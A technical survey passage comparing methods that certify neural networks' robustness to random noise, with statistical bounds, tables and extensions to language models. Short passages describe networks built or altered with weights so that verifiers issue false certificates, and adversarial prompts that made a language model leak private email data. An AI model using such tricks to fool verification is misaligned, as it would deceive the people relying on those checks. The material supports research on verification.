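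On MNIST, with δ = 10⁻³⁵, the test certified 99% of images at radius 0.015 and 85% at radius 0.1, taking about one second per image. DeepPoly, an incomplete worst-case verifier, certified 82% and 22% at the same radii. On ImageNet, with δ = 10⁻¹⁵, the test certified 81% of images for a ResNet-50 at radius 0.02, using 1,537 network runs on average. The same number of independent draws without a failure would only certify a failure probability below 0.3%, at an error rate of 1%.

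### Better walks and a bound in the wrong direction

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients to help the walks reach low margins faster, so the method is no longer black-box. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of small language models to estimate output probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Its walks follow the gradient of a distribution fitted to the activations, so any mismatch between the fitted and true distributions biases the estimate, even if the walks are perfect. Neither method provides an upper limit on p with a proven error rate.

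Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, prove a bound that holds at every level at once, even if the user stops early. They replace the margin with a score that measures how close an input's learned representation is to those of known failures. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate p̂ satisfies

p̂ ≤ p/α.

This bound limits overestimation and gives a lower limit on p, p ≥ αp̂, but certifying robustness requires an upper limit. Even an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy the bound. Also, p is the probability that the score passes a threshold, which equals the violation probability only if the score identifies failures correctly.

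The proof assumes that, on average, the estimate at each level does not exceed the true conditional probability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample could bias the estimate in either direction. They report that the assumption held in their experiments, but the main test did not involve very rare events. On 100 MNIST images, SCARCE estimated an average failure rate of about 0.403%, close to the result from a million direct draws per image, while a standard splitting method gave 0.96%. At a failure rate of 0.4%, direct sampling needs only about 25,000 draws for a 10% relative error.

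### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws noise from a different distribution that produces failures more often. If f is the density of the original noise and q the density of the new one, each failure at z gets weight f(z)/q(z), and every other draw gets weight zero. The average weight over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p as long as q is positive wherever a failure can occur.

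A good q is hard to find. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to locate failures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack working well and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tries to cover the most likely failure points of an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, and finds that even this small network has a huge number of them. Missing a failure region can badly bias the estimate. In a two-dimensional example with three failure regions in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a standard adaptive method missed one and gave a biased estimate.

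Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain a valid upper limit by drawing a fixed share of the samples from the original noise. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed W = 2. With Z̄ as the average weighted failure and V as its sample variance, the limit is

p ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V ln(2/α)/n ) + 7W ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

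This holds with probability at least 1 − α for any network, including one with isolated failure regions, if both densities are known and the sampling distribution is fixed before the n draws. But the last term alone requires 46 billion draws to certify δ = 10⁻⁹ at α = 10⁻⁴, five times as many as the exact binomial test needs when no draw fails.

The bound is useful when p is close to the tolerance. If p = 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, the bound with an ideal q would certify δ = 10⁻⁹ after about 460 billion draws, while the binomial test would need about 1.3 trillion. Dietrich and colleagues saw this kind of gain on a cruise-control model, where the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial test.

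## When the noise distribution is unknown or an attacker chooses the noise

The guarantees above hold only for a stated noise distribution or family of distributions. Two distributions with the same radius can cause very different error rates. Weng and colleagues added random noise to 100 correctly classified test images for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They used uniform noise, which takes any value between −ε and ε at each pixel, and Bernoulli noise, which takes only the values −ε and +ε, each with probability one half. At ε = 0.25, a two-layer convolutional MNIST network with ReLUs misclassified 25% of the images under uniform noise and 72% under Bernoulli noise. Bernoulli noise caused at least as many misclassifications as uniform noise in every comparison they report.

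An image presumably counts as fooled if a single draw changes the answer, so these percentages depend on the number of draws and are not violation probabilities. The paper reports at most 300,000 draws but doesn't specify whether that is per image or for all 100 images together. For an image with a violation probability of 10⁻⁵, 300,000 draws would include a failure 95% of the time, but 3,000 draws, its share if the total were split evenly, would include one only 3% of the time. Oddly, uniform noise fooled 91% of the images on a two-layer tanh network at ε = 0.25 but only 35% at ε = 0.30. The images or the number of draws may have varied between radii, so only comparisons at the same radius are informative.

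Bernoulli noise is stronger than uniform noise because it moves every pixel by the full ε, so its standard deviation is ε rather than 0.58ε. In the earlier linear example, with margin 5 + z₁ + … + z₁₀₀ and ε = 0.1, switching from uniform to Bernoulli noise raises the violation probability from about 10⁻¹⁹ to 9 × 10⁻⁸. PROVEN's certificate for bounded noise covers both distributions, but a certificate computed from samples covers only the distribution they were drawn from.

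### Carrying a certificate over to other noise

A certificate for one distribution can still imply a weaker one for another. Let f₀ be the density of the noise in the certificate and f₁ the density of the noise that actually occurs, and suppose that f₁(z) ≤ κ·f₀(z) for every z. Let F be the set of noise values that change the network's answer. Then

p₁ = ∫_F f₁(z) dz ≤ κ ∫_F f₀(z) dz = κ·p₀.

For any network, changing the noise distribution from f₀ to f₁ multiplies the violation probability by at most κ, so a certificate for the tolerance δ/κ under f₀ also certifies the tolerance δ under f₁.

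This rule works well when the noise has few random parameters. Suppose an analyst certifies an image for rotations by a uniformly random angle between −10° and 10°. If the real angles have a triangular density that peaks at zero, then κ = 2, and the tolerance only doubles. The rule cannot extend a certificate from uniform to Bernoulli noise. Uniform noise has probability zero of landing on a corner of the ball, so no finite κ exists.

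When the noise on each pixel is independent, the pixels' density ratios multiply. If the real density of each pixel's noise is up to 1% higher than assumed, κ can reach 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400, for an MNIST image and 2 × 10¹³ for a CIFAR-10 image. To certify δ = 10⁻⁴ on MNIST despite this error, an analyst would need about 225 million clean draws instead of 92,099. κ can be large even when the real noise is milder than assumed. Reducing the standard deviation of Gaussian noise by 1% normally makes failures rarer, but it raises the density at the centre, so κ is about 2,600 for 784 pixels.

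The rule is so pessimistic because the ratio may reach κ only in a region where the noise almost never falls. Suppose each pixel's noise density is 1% higher than assumed for positive values and 1% lower for negative ones. The ratio reaches 2,400 only if all 784 values are positive, which has probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ under the assumed noise. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all failure regions with the same probability under f₀, the one with the highest probability under f₁ consists of the points with the highest ratio f₁/f₀. Here those are the draws with the most positive values. By a normal approximation, a region with probability 10⁻⁴ under the assumed noise has probability at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴ under the real noise.

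This calculation requires both densities, while the first rule requires only κ. It also assumes that the pixels are independent. If they are correlated, knowing each pixel's density to within 1% does not bound the ratio of the joint densities.

### Searching for a harmful distribution

Wang and colleagues, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoid naming one distribution. Let P be a set of admissible noise distributions, all confined to the ball of radius ε. Their *non-parametric probabilistic robustness* is the lowest probability, over all distributions in P, that the network keeps the correct answer:

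inf over ω in P of P( answer unchanged ), with Z drawn from ω.

If P contains every distribution on the ball, it includes those that always return the same point, so a single bad input brings the value down to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the definition then coincides with worst-case robustness. For any smaller P, the value lies between worst-case robustness and the probability under any one member of P. If the scores are continuous, restricting P to distributions with a density is not enough to make the definition differ from worst-case robustness, because a density can put all its weight on a small neighbourhood of a single bad input.

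Limiting the density of the noise would give the definition more content. If P contains all densities up to κ times the uniform one, the highest violation probability in P is min(1, κp), where p is the violation probability under uniform noise. The worst density is κ times the uniform one throughout the failure region or, if κp ≥ 1, places all of the noise there. A certificate for uniform noise at tolerance δ/κ would therefore guarantee tolerance δ for every density in P.

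Wang and colleagues instead search a family of distributions that a small neural network produces. The network takes the image's features, its label, or both, and outputs the parameters of a mixture of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians. A simpler version uses the same mixture for every image. Each draw from the mixture has 128 or 256 coordinates. Interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image, and a scaled tanh function keeps every pixel change within the radius. The small network trains for 50 passes over correctly classified images to produce noise that lowers the classifier's margin, while the classifier stays fixed. The estimate is the share of fresh draws on test images that leave the classifier's prediction correct.

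In *PRASS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already searched over noise distributions to train more robust networks.

The table gives some of the results at radius 16/255. All figures are percentages relative to the accuracy on clean images. Motion blur is at its mildest setting.

| Data and network | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Motion blur | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.21 | 76.29 | 73.65 | 0.00 |
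| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.94 | 86.84 | 76.45 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 91.48 | 58.65 | 60.18 | 0.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 95.17 | 53.20 | 33.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 99.84 | 95.59 | 89.34 | 51.53 |

Learned noise causes violations far more often than uniform noise of the same radius. On the first network, it raises the average violation probability from 2.8% to 23.7%.

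The output is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the learned distribution is only one member of P and a worse one may exist. Its failure rate is a lower bound on the worst failure rate in P. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the search to Gaussian mixtures can only make the result less conservative.

Their additional experiments suggest that the shortfall is large. Without the interpolation step, one version of the search lowered the first network's score to 36.92%, about half the value in the table. They left this version out of the main experiments because training required heavy computation, was unstable, and scaled poorly to larger images. The search also misses harmful distributions within its own family. Noise that could depend on both the image and the label left 76.27% of answers correct, while noise that depended only on the label left 64.88%. Letting the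 noise also depend on the image can only lower the true minimum, so the search that allowed this must have stopped well short of it.

Motion blur scored lower than the learned noise on 16 of the 21 networks. This is consistent with the definition because blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255. However, an engineer cannot treat the estimate as a lower bound on a network's score under the disturbances a camera will meet.

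### How the gap grows with dimension

The first row of the table runs from 97% under uniform noise to 0% under attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) explain this difference geometrically in *Robustness of classifiers*. They compare two Euclidean (ℓ2) distances from x₀: the distance r to the nearest input with a different answer, and the distance to such an input along a line in a random direction.

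If the boundary between two classes is flat, an attacker can reach it by moving a distance r along w, the unit vector perpendicular to it. A step of length t along a random unit vector v changes the input's distance to the boundary by t·|v·w|. The squares of v's d coordinates sum to 1, so its component along w is typically about 1/√d. A line through the input in a random direction therefore typically reaches the boundary at a distance of about √d·r. For ImageNet images, √d is nearly 400. In high dimensions, about 5% of random lines reach the boundary within 0.51√d·r, and half need more than 1.48√d·r.

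Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with curved boundaries, but only if the boundaries are nearly flat. They measure flatness by the largest ball that fits on each side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For a single random line, two classes and MNIST images, the balls must have a radius of about four million times r for the result to hold with 80% probability. They did not estimate how large these balls are because this is hard to approximate in high dimensions. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked almost straight except where two of them met.

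Their experiments support the predicted scaling for an attacker with partial control. If the attacker can choose the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the theory predicts a distance of √(d/m)·r, where r is the distance for an attacker with full control. On 1,000 ImageNet images with m = d/100, the measured distance for the network VGG-19 averaged 1.04 times the prediction. An attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest possible one.

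*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the √d result to those two kinds of noise for linear classifiers with random weights. Weng and colleagues object that its analysis of neural networks cannot provide certificates because it assumes the boundaries are locally flat, which is difficult to verify.

A flat boundary also links the violation probability to the distance. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate has a total length of about σ√d, but its component along w has a standard deviation of only σ. The violation probability is therefore Φ(−r/σ), and solving for r gives

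r = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows an image for which an attack found an error at a distance of 0.12. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to the same image caused errors about 1.7% of the time. A flat boundary with that error rate would lie at a distance of 0.106, close to the distance the attack found.

### From Gaussian noise to a worst-case radius

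When the boundary is curved, the nearest bad input can be much closer than the distance this formula gives. Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that the formula provably holds. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier that returns, for each input x, the class the original network most often assigns to x plus Gaussian noise.

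An attacker who moves the input by a vector u shifts the whole noise distribution by u. The density ratio of the shifted and the original Gaussian has no upper limit, so the κ rule is useless here. The Neyman–Pearson argument still works. The points with the highest ratio lie beyond a plane perpendicular to u, so the most harmful failure region of probability p is everything on the far side of such a plane. After the shift, the violation probability is at most

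Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖u‖₂/σ ).

As long as this is below one half, the original class keeps its majority and the smoothed classifier's answer does not change. This holds for every u shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p),

the same expression as for the flat boundary. An upper limit on p is enough. If 917 draws leave the answer unchanged, the exact binomial test bounds p by 1% at α = 10⁻⁴, and the certified radius is 2.33σ. A bound of p ≤ 10⁻⁴ takes 92,099 clean draws and gives 3.72σ, so a hundred times as many draws enlarge the radius by only 60%. Multi-level splitting could estimate much smaller probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues rejected it because it appeared to lack formal guarantees.

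Cohen and colleagues also prove that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. For a linear network with two classes, smoothing does not change the classifier, and R is the true distance to the boundary.

In general, the certificate does not apply to the original network. Suppose the network fails only inside a tiny ball next to x₀. Gaussian noise almost never lands there, so the smoothed classifier has a large certified radius, but an attacker can fool the original network with an imperceptible change. To benefit from the certificate, a user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

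The inequality does bound the original network's failure probability if random noise is still present. Suppose p = 10⁻⁴ at x₀, and an attacker moves the input by a distance σ before the sensor adds its Gaussian noise. The original network then fails with probability at most Φ(−3.72 + 1), or 0.33%.

Smoothing scales to ImageNet, but it lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of clean images correctly and was certifiably correct on 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, these figures were 44% on clean images and 12% at a radius of 3. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several later results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed classifiers.

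The certified radii are also small if the attacker can change every pixel. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of at most 0.0013 to every colour value, about a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

### Noise without an adversary

Sensor noise and rounding occur without an adversary, as do the vibration and temperature drift that Wang and colleagues mention and the weather and electromagnetic interference that Zhang and colleagues cite in the PRASS paper. Many functional perturbations, such as blur and rotation, also arise by accident. For most ordinarily trained networks in the table, AutoAttack finds a bad input within radius 16/255 of virtually every image, so a worst-case certificate at that radius is impossible for those images. A bound on the violation probability can still distinguish a network that fails in 3% of draws from one that fails in 0.01%.

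Black-box methods can work with an unknown noise distribution because they need only samples from it, not a formula. Engineers can record independent examples of a camera's noise and use them in the exact binomial test. The recordings have to match the conditions of use. Wang and colleagues point out that noise can increase in dark parts of an image and that motion blur can depend on an object's speed. Frames taken moments apart may share the same disturbance, in which case they are not independent.

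A small violation probability can still mean frequent failures. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames per hour, so a network with a violation probability of 10⁻⁴ per frame gives about 11 wrong answers per hour.

Repetition also helps attackers who know nothing about the network. Wang and colleagues cite attackers who try random noise as one reason to study probabilistic robustness. If the violation probability is 10⁻⁴, such an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. An attacker who can compute gradients does not rely on chance, so a bound on the violation probability gives no protection. Against that attacker, a user needs a worst-case certificate for the deployed classifier, whether that is the original network or a smoothed one.

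## Tightness, soundness and scale compared

All the methods described so far are meant to show that p ≤ δ for a known noise distribution. They differ in the information they need about the network, what can make a certificate false, and how much computation they take. The table labels guarantees in three ways. A *proof* follows with certainty from the network's weights. A *statistical* certificate is false with probability at most α, whatever the network. A *conditional* certificate has a stated error rate that holds only under an assumption the method does not check. Unless the table gives another setting, draw counts are for δ = 1%, α = 10⁻⁴ and the case where no draw changes the answer.

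| Method | Access | Noise | Guarantee | Assumption | Cost per certificate | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVEN | weights | independent, bounded | proof | none | under 0.2 seconds | 7-layer convolutional (TinyImageNet) |
| PV | weights | boxes of computable probability | proof | none | seconds with 5 inputs, often over 120 seconds with 784 | residual networks (CIFAR-100) |
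| Probabilistic hulls | weights | as for PV | proof | none | 47 to 386 seconds with 5 inputs | 6 layers of 50 neurons |
| BaB-prob | weights | any with a known distribution | conditional, as tested | choosing splits does not bias the estimates | up to the 120-second limit | residual networks (CIFAR-100) |
| Exact binomial test | outputs | any | statistical | none | 917 draws | vision-language models |
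| Smallest sampled margin | scores | any | statistical | none | 917 draws | 25 layers |
| PROVERO | outputs | any | statistical | none | about 69,300 draws (θ = η = 0.5%) | ImageNet networks, up to 50 million hidden neurons |
| PRoA | class probabilities | any | statistical | none | about 97,600 draws | Vision Transformer, 87 million parameters |
| CC-Cert | class probabilities | any | conditional | coefficient of variation near 1 | 6,000 draws (default) | ResNet-18 |
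| Multi-level splitting | scores | known density | conditional, estimate only | walks reach all failure regions | 5 to 15 minutes | DenseNet, 2 million parameters |
| Last-particle test | scores | known density | conditional | as for splitting | about 1,500 runs at δ = 10⁻¹⁵ | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |

### Proofs, statistical guarantees and unchecked assumptions

PROVEN's label in the table applies only to independent bounded noise, and BaB-prob's applies to the tested version, which estimates its case probabilities.

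The statistical methods require no assumptions about the network, but they need independent draws from the stated noise distribution. For PROVERO, the label applies only to a "Yes", because a wrong "No" can occur with probability above α.

With a conditional method, the analyst cannot say how often certificates are false. Comparing the method's results with known answers gives some evidence, but only for networks small enough to have known answers. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compares RoMA, a sampling-based estimator, with Exact Count, which computes the exact share of bad inputs. The two differed by at most 1% wherever Exact Count finished within 24 hours, and RoMA took about eight minutes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes this as confirmation that statistical verification can be accurate enough for mission-critical uses.

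An estimator with an error of one percentage point is too coarse for small tolerances, because it cannot distinguish a violation probability of 0.01% from one of 0.9%. Plain sampling also achieves this accuracy, with a proven error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 49,500 draws estimate any violation probability to within one percentage point, with at most an α = 10⁻⁴ probability of a larger error. At one millisecond per draw, this takes 50 seconds.

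### Rounding error

Proofs derived from a network's weights usually assume that the network computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so its output can depend on the order of the operations. For example, evaluated from left to right in single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the real-number network instead of the deployed one.

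For ordinary networks, the floating-point problem is small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a worst-case certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. On three normally trained image classifiers running in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

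Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and an attack refuted 24 of these certificates. With the same change, the attack refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The number of false certificates may be higher, since the attack does not find every bad input.

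A probabilistic certificate is less sensitive to rounding than a worst-case one, because a few bad inputs have almost no probability. To make it sound for the deployed network, let e be an upper limit on the rounding error of the margin anywhere in the ball. A negative computed margin then implies an exact margin below e, and so

p ≤ P( A·X + d < e ).

In PROVEN's formulas, this replaces the central margin μ with μ − e. Murray derives such a limit for worst-case certificates, and the resulting check still takes only milliseconds per input. The verifier must also round the weights A and the constant d safely when it computes them.

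Sampling methods run the network itself, so their counts include rounding effects. But they have to run it in the environment where it will be used, because a network of the kind Szász and colleagues built could pass every test on one graphics card and fail on another.

### Tightness on one task

If an analyst wants to certify δ = 1% at α = 10⁻⁴ and no draw changes the network's answer, the exact binomial test needs 917 draws. A confidence sequence with a uniform prior needs 1,654 but lets the analyst stop at any time. The simplified scenario formula needs 2,043 draws, Hoeffding's inequality needs 46,052, and the formula that Zhang and colleagues use in PRoA needs about 97,600. At the speed they measured for ResNetV2-50, the draws for the PRoA formula would take more than four minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for the exact test.

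The same gap appears when the number of draws is fixed. After 10,000 draws without a failure, the exact test bounds the violation probability at 0.092% and PRoA bounds it at 3.1%.

A bound computed from the network's weights needs no random samples, but it may certify nothing at the radius of interest. For example, PROVEN's average margins on MNIST at radius 0.1 were all negative.

Depth is the main reason, because loose bounds in one layer widen the computed ranges in the next. If a neuron is uncertain, meaning its input range l to u includes zero, the upper line lies above the ReLU by as much as u|l|/(u + |l|). This gap doubles when l and u both double. Each uncertain neuron can therefore lower the bound on the margin but cannot raise it above the true margin. These losses add up across a layer, while the neurons' real responses to random noise partly cancel.

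*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The true output lies between −33.0 and 18.9. CROWN's bounds are −42.0 and 24.3, which is 28% wider than the true range.

The effect is much larger in trained networks. On Wang and Tsiotras's MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, PROVEN settled 67% of cases at two hidden layers, 20% at six and 7% at ten. The share settled by BaB-prob-ordered fell more slowly, from 100% to 93% and then 57%. On convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 32 channels, PROVEN settled 87% of cases at two layers, 33% at three and 3% at four.

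Marzari and colleagues try to stop this growth with a hybrid method, PT-LiRPA. It replaces each neuron's computed range with the range of values seen in random draws, which is narrower and so gives tighter lines. They report certified radii up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN and up to 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing.

PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee is only that, with confidence 1 − α, its tighter lines are valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of uniform noise. A user who accepts this can instead sample the margin directly, which needs no lines and far fewer draws. For 1,000 neurons at δ = 1% and α = 10⁻⁴, the PT-LiRPA formula requires 1.6 million draws per neuron, compared with 917 draws for the margin.

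The formula is also wrong because it gives the confidence for a one-sided limit, while the method uses both the minimum and the maximum. For a single neuron, 917 draws leave a 0.1% chance that the range covers less than 99% of the noise, ten times the intended 0.01%. 1,171 draws would fix this.

Marzari and colleagues also argue from extreme value theory that the sampled range represents a neuron's actual range over the whole ball, but this cannot be true in general. For a first-layer neuron with equal weights on 784 pixels, 10,000 draws of uniform noise typically span only about 8% of the true range, because the neuron reaches its extremes only when all the pixels are at their maximum or all are at their minimum.

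The number of draws a sampling method needs depends on the tolerance δ but not on the network's depth. Lowering δ from 1% to 10⁻⁴ raises the number from 917 to 92,099 for the exact test, and from about 97,600 to about a billion for PRoA. The same change raises the factor √(2 ln(1/δ)) in PROVEN's condition only from 3.03 to 4.29, and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ raises it to 6.79. Weight-based methods are therefore most useful for very small tolerances on shallow networks. For a deep network and a tolerance of 1%, sampling is tighter and takes less computation.

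### The lack of a common benchmark

No published test appears to compare all these methods on one benchmark. Wang and Tsiotras come closest, comparing PROVEN, PV, BaB-prob and the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues on the same networks. On the CIFAR-100 networks from VNN-COMP, the better version of BaB-prob settled 57% of cases, PROVEN 49% and PV 7%.

That comparison includes no sampling certificates, even though its authors used *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based verification, to compute the correct answers to their toy problems. Those answers are accurate to within 0.1 percentage points at a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 5 million samples, which are easy to run on a toy network.

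Other papers compare two or three methods at a time, with tolerances from 10⁻¹⁰ to 25% and different kinds of noise, so their percentages cannot be combined into a ranking. Tuning also makes comparison harder, because Li and colleagues searched over sampling weights and tree depths for each benchmark. A user with a new network would have to repeat that search or accept slower settings.

### Language models and image generators

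Certificates published in 2025 and 2026 cover language models with up to about eight billion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the largest network in PRoA's tests. For these models, the random noise is a change to a prompt's wording or layout, such as a typing error, that keeps its meaning.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on nine classification tasks. The first token the model generates determines its answer, so each answer has a score and a margin. The researchers took 200 examples per task and changed each prompt in 200 random ways. Format changes altered the prompt's template, while text changes added typing errors, invisible characters and markup.

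Their certificate compares the margin on the clean prompt with the average drop that the changes cause. Let ρ be the clean margin, s the average drop and σ the drop's standard deviation. In the simplest form of the argument, if ρ > s, Chebyshev's inequality gives

p ≤ σ² / (ρ − s)².

A tolerance of 10% then requires ρ ≥ s + 3.16σ. If the average drop s is large, an example fails this condition even when σ is tiny. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract from each score a linear function of the model's internal features, which they fit to cancel the average shift. This correction requires access to the weights but no retraining.

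The table shows the share of examples certified at a tolerance of 10%, before and after the correction.

| Model | Prompt change | Chebyshev (%) | Hoeffding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | format | 7.9 → 17.4 | 0 → 6.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | format | 8.9 → 36.4 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | format | 9.4 → 55.7 | 0 → 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | text | 20.7 → 29.5 | 4.8 → 6.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | text | 8.8 → 13.5 | 2.7 → 1.6 |
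| Qwen-3-8B | text | 32.4 → 63.8 | 12.4 → 31.0 |

The correction usually helps, but it lowers accuracy on clean prompts. The average relative loss was 3% to 5% for format changes. For text changes, it ranged from 1% for Qwen to 16% for Llama. The tasks were also harder than average, since the evaluation included only those where the changes reduced accuracy by more than 1%.

The certified shares are low partly because the inequalities are loose. If the drop were normally distributed, a tolerance of 10% would require only ρ ≥ s + 1.28σ. Certified examples kept nearly 100% accuracy on changed prompts, far above the guaranteed 90%, and Zhou and colleagues call their guarantees conservative.

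The exact binomial test could use the same 200 changed prompts without estimating s or σ. At δ = 10% and α = 10⁻⁴, it certifies an example if at most five answers change. It would work on a model whose weights are secret, but it would not show how to improve the model.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply the binomial approach to families of prompts. Lumos is a programming language for describing scenarios as graphs. The program repeatedly samples a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt and checks the model's response. The Clopper–Pearson method then bounds the probability of a good response over all such prompts, so the certificate covers a distribution of scenarios rather than noise around one input.

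For images of right turns in the rain, the upper bound on how often the vision-language model Qwen-VL gives safe driving advice was 10%. In another test, Qwen-3 with four billion parameters revealed private email information under adversarial prompts with a probability of at least 24%, at 95% confidence. These bounds certify failure, which takes few samples when failures are common. When failures are rare, the sample may contain none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit on the failure probability is then zero, so the test cannot show that failure is possible.

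Chaudhary and colleagues chose sampling because they consider weight-based verification unworkable for such models. They argue that it does not scale, loses too much precision and needs weights that companies keep secret. However, Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification, which bounds how much a network can amplify any change to its input, has scaled to billion-parameter models, though those certificates concern worst-case robustness.

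Image generators are also difficult to certify because they have no class label that could change, and the same prompt produces a different image each time. *ProTIP* (2024) was the first work to define and verify probabilistic robustness for text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion under random changes to the prompt. It also used its method to rank common defences against such changes. It appears to have no successor from 2025 or 2026.

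Deciding whether a changed prompt has altered such a model's behaviour requires comparing two sets of random images, and this comparison can be wrong. If it misses 20% of the harmful changes, an upper limit of 1% on their observed rate means the true rate could be as high as 1.25%.

### Certificates for many inputs

The error rate α applies to a single certificate. If an analyst tests 1,000 images at α = 10⁻⁴ each, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of any false certificate is at most 10%. The actual chance can reach 9.5% if every image violates the tolerance by a tiny amount and each test uses its own random samples. False certificates this rare hardly affect the reported share of certified images, but they matter more if a single one could cause harm.

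Reducing the joint error takes relatively few extra samples. For a 10⁻⁴ chance of any false certificate among 1,000 images, each test needs α = 10⁻⁷. At δ = 1%, this takes 1,604 draws per image without a failure, compared with 917 at α = 10⁻⁴. Proofs from the weights need no such adjustment because they have no chance of error to accumulate across images.

Papers do not always make this adjustment. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies defences for 50 harmful prompts, using a million random samples and an error rate of 1% for each prompt. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs. The paper explicitly disclaims joint coverage, and the union bound guarantees only that the chance of at least one error is no more than 50%. An error rate of 0.02% per prompt would have reduced that bound to 1%. For a prompt with no failures in a million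 samples, the stricter rate would raise the upper limit on the failure probability only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Choosing the best of several candidates requires the same correction, even if the analyst reports only one certificate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tests N candidate instructions for a language model that screens out attacks. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound each instruction's rate of missed attacks, allotting each bound 1/N of the total error rate, then chooses among the instructions that pass. Without the division by N, the choice would favour instructions that passed by luck.

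Certificates for a random sample of inputs can also support a claim about untested inputs. If a share q of all inputs meets the tolerance, a randomly chosen input receives a certificate with probability at most q + α. If 900 of 1,000 random images receive one, the exact binomial test shows that this probability is at least about 86%, with an error rate of 10⁻⁴. Therefore, at least about 86% of all inputs from the same source meet the tolerance.

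*BEAVER* (2025) combines proofs and sampling in this way to measure risk. For each prompt, it computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model gives a risky response. It then applies the Clopper–Pearson method to 300 random prompts per task. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the privacy task were risky, at 95% confidence. Because the sample has only 300 prompts, the upper limit on the risky share would be 1% at this confidence, and 3% at α = 10⁻⁴, even if none of them were risky.
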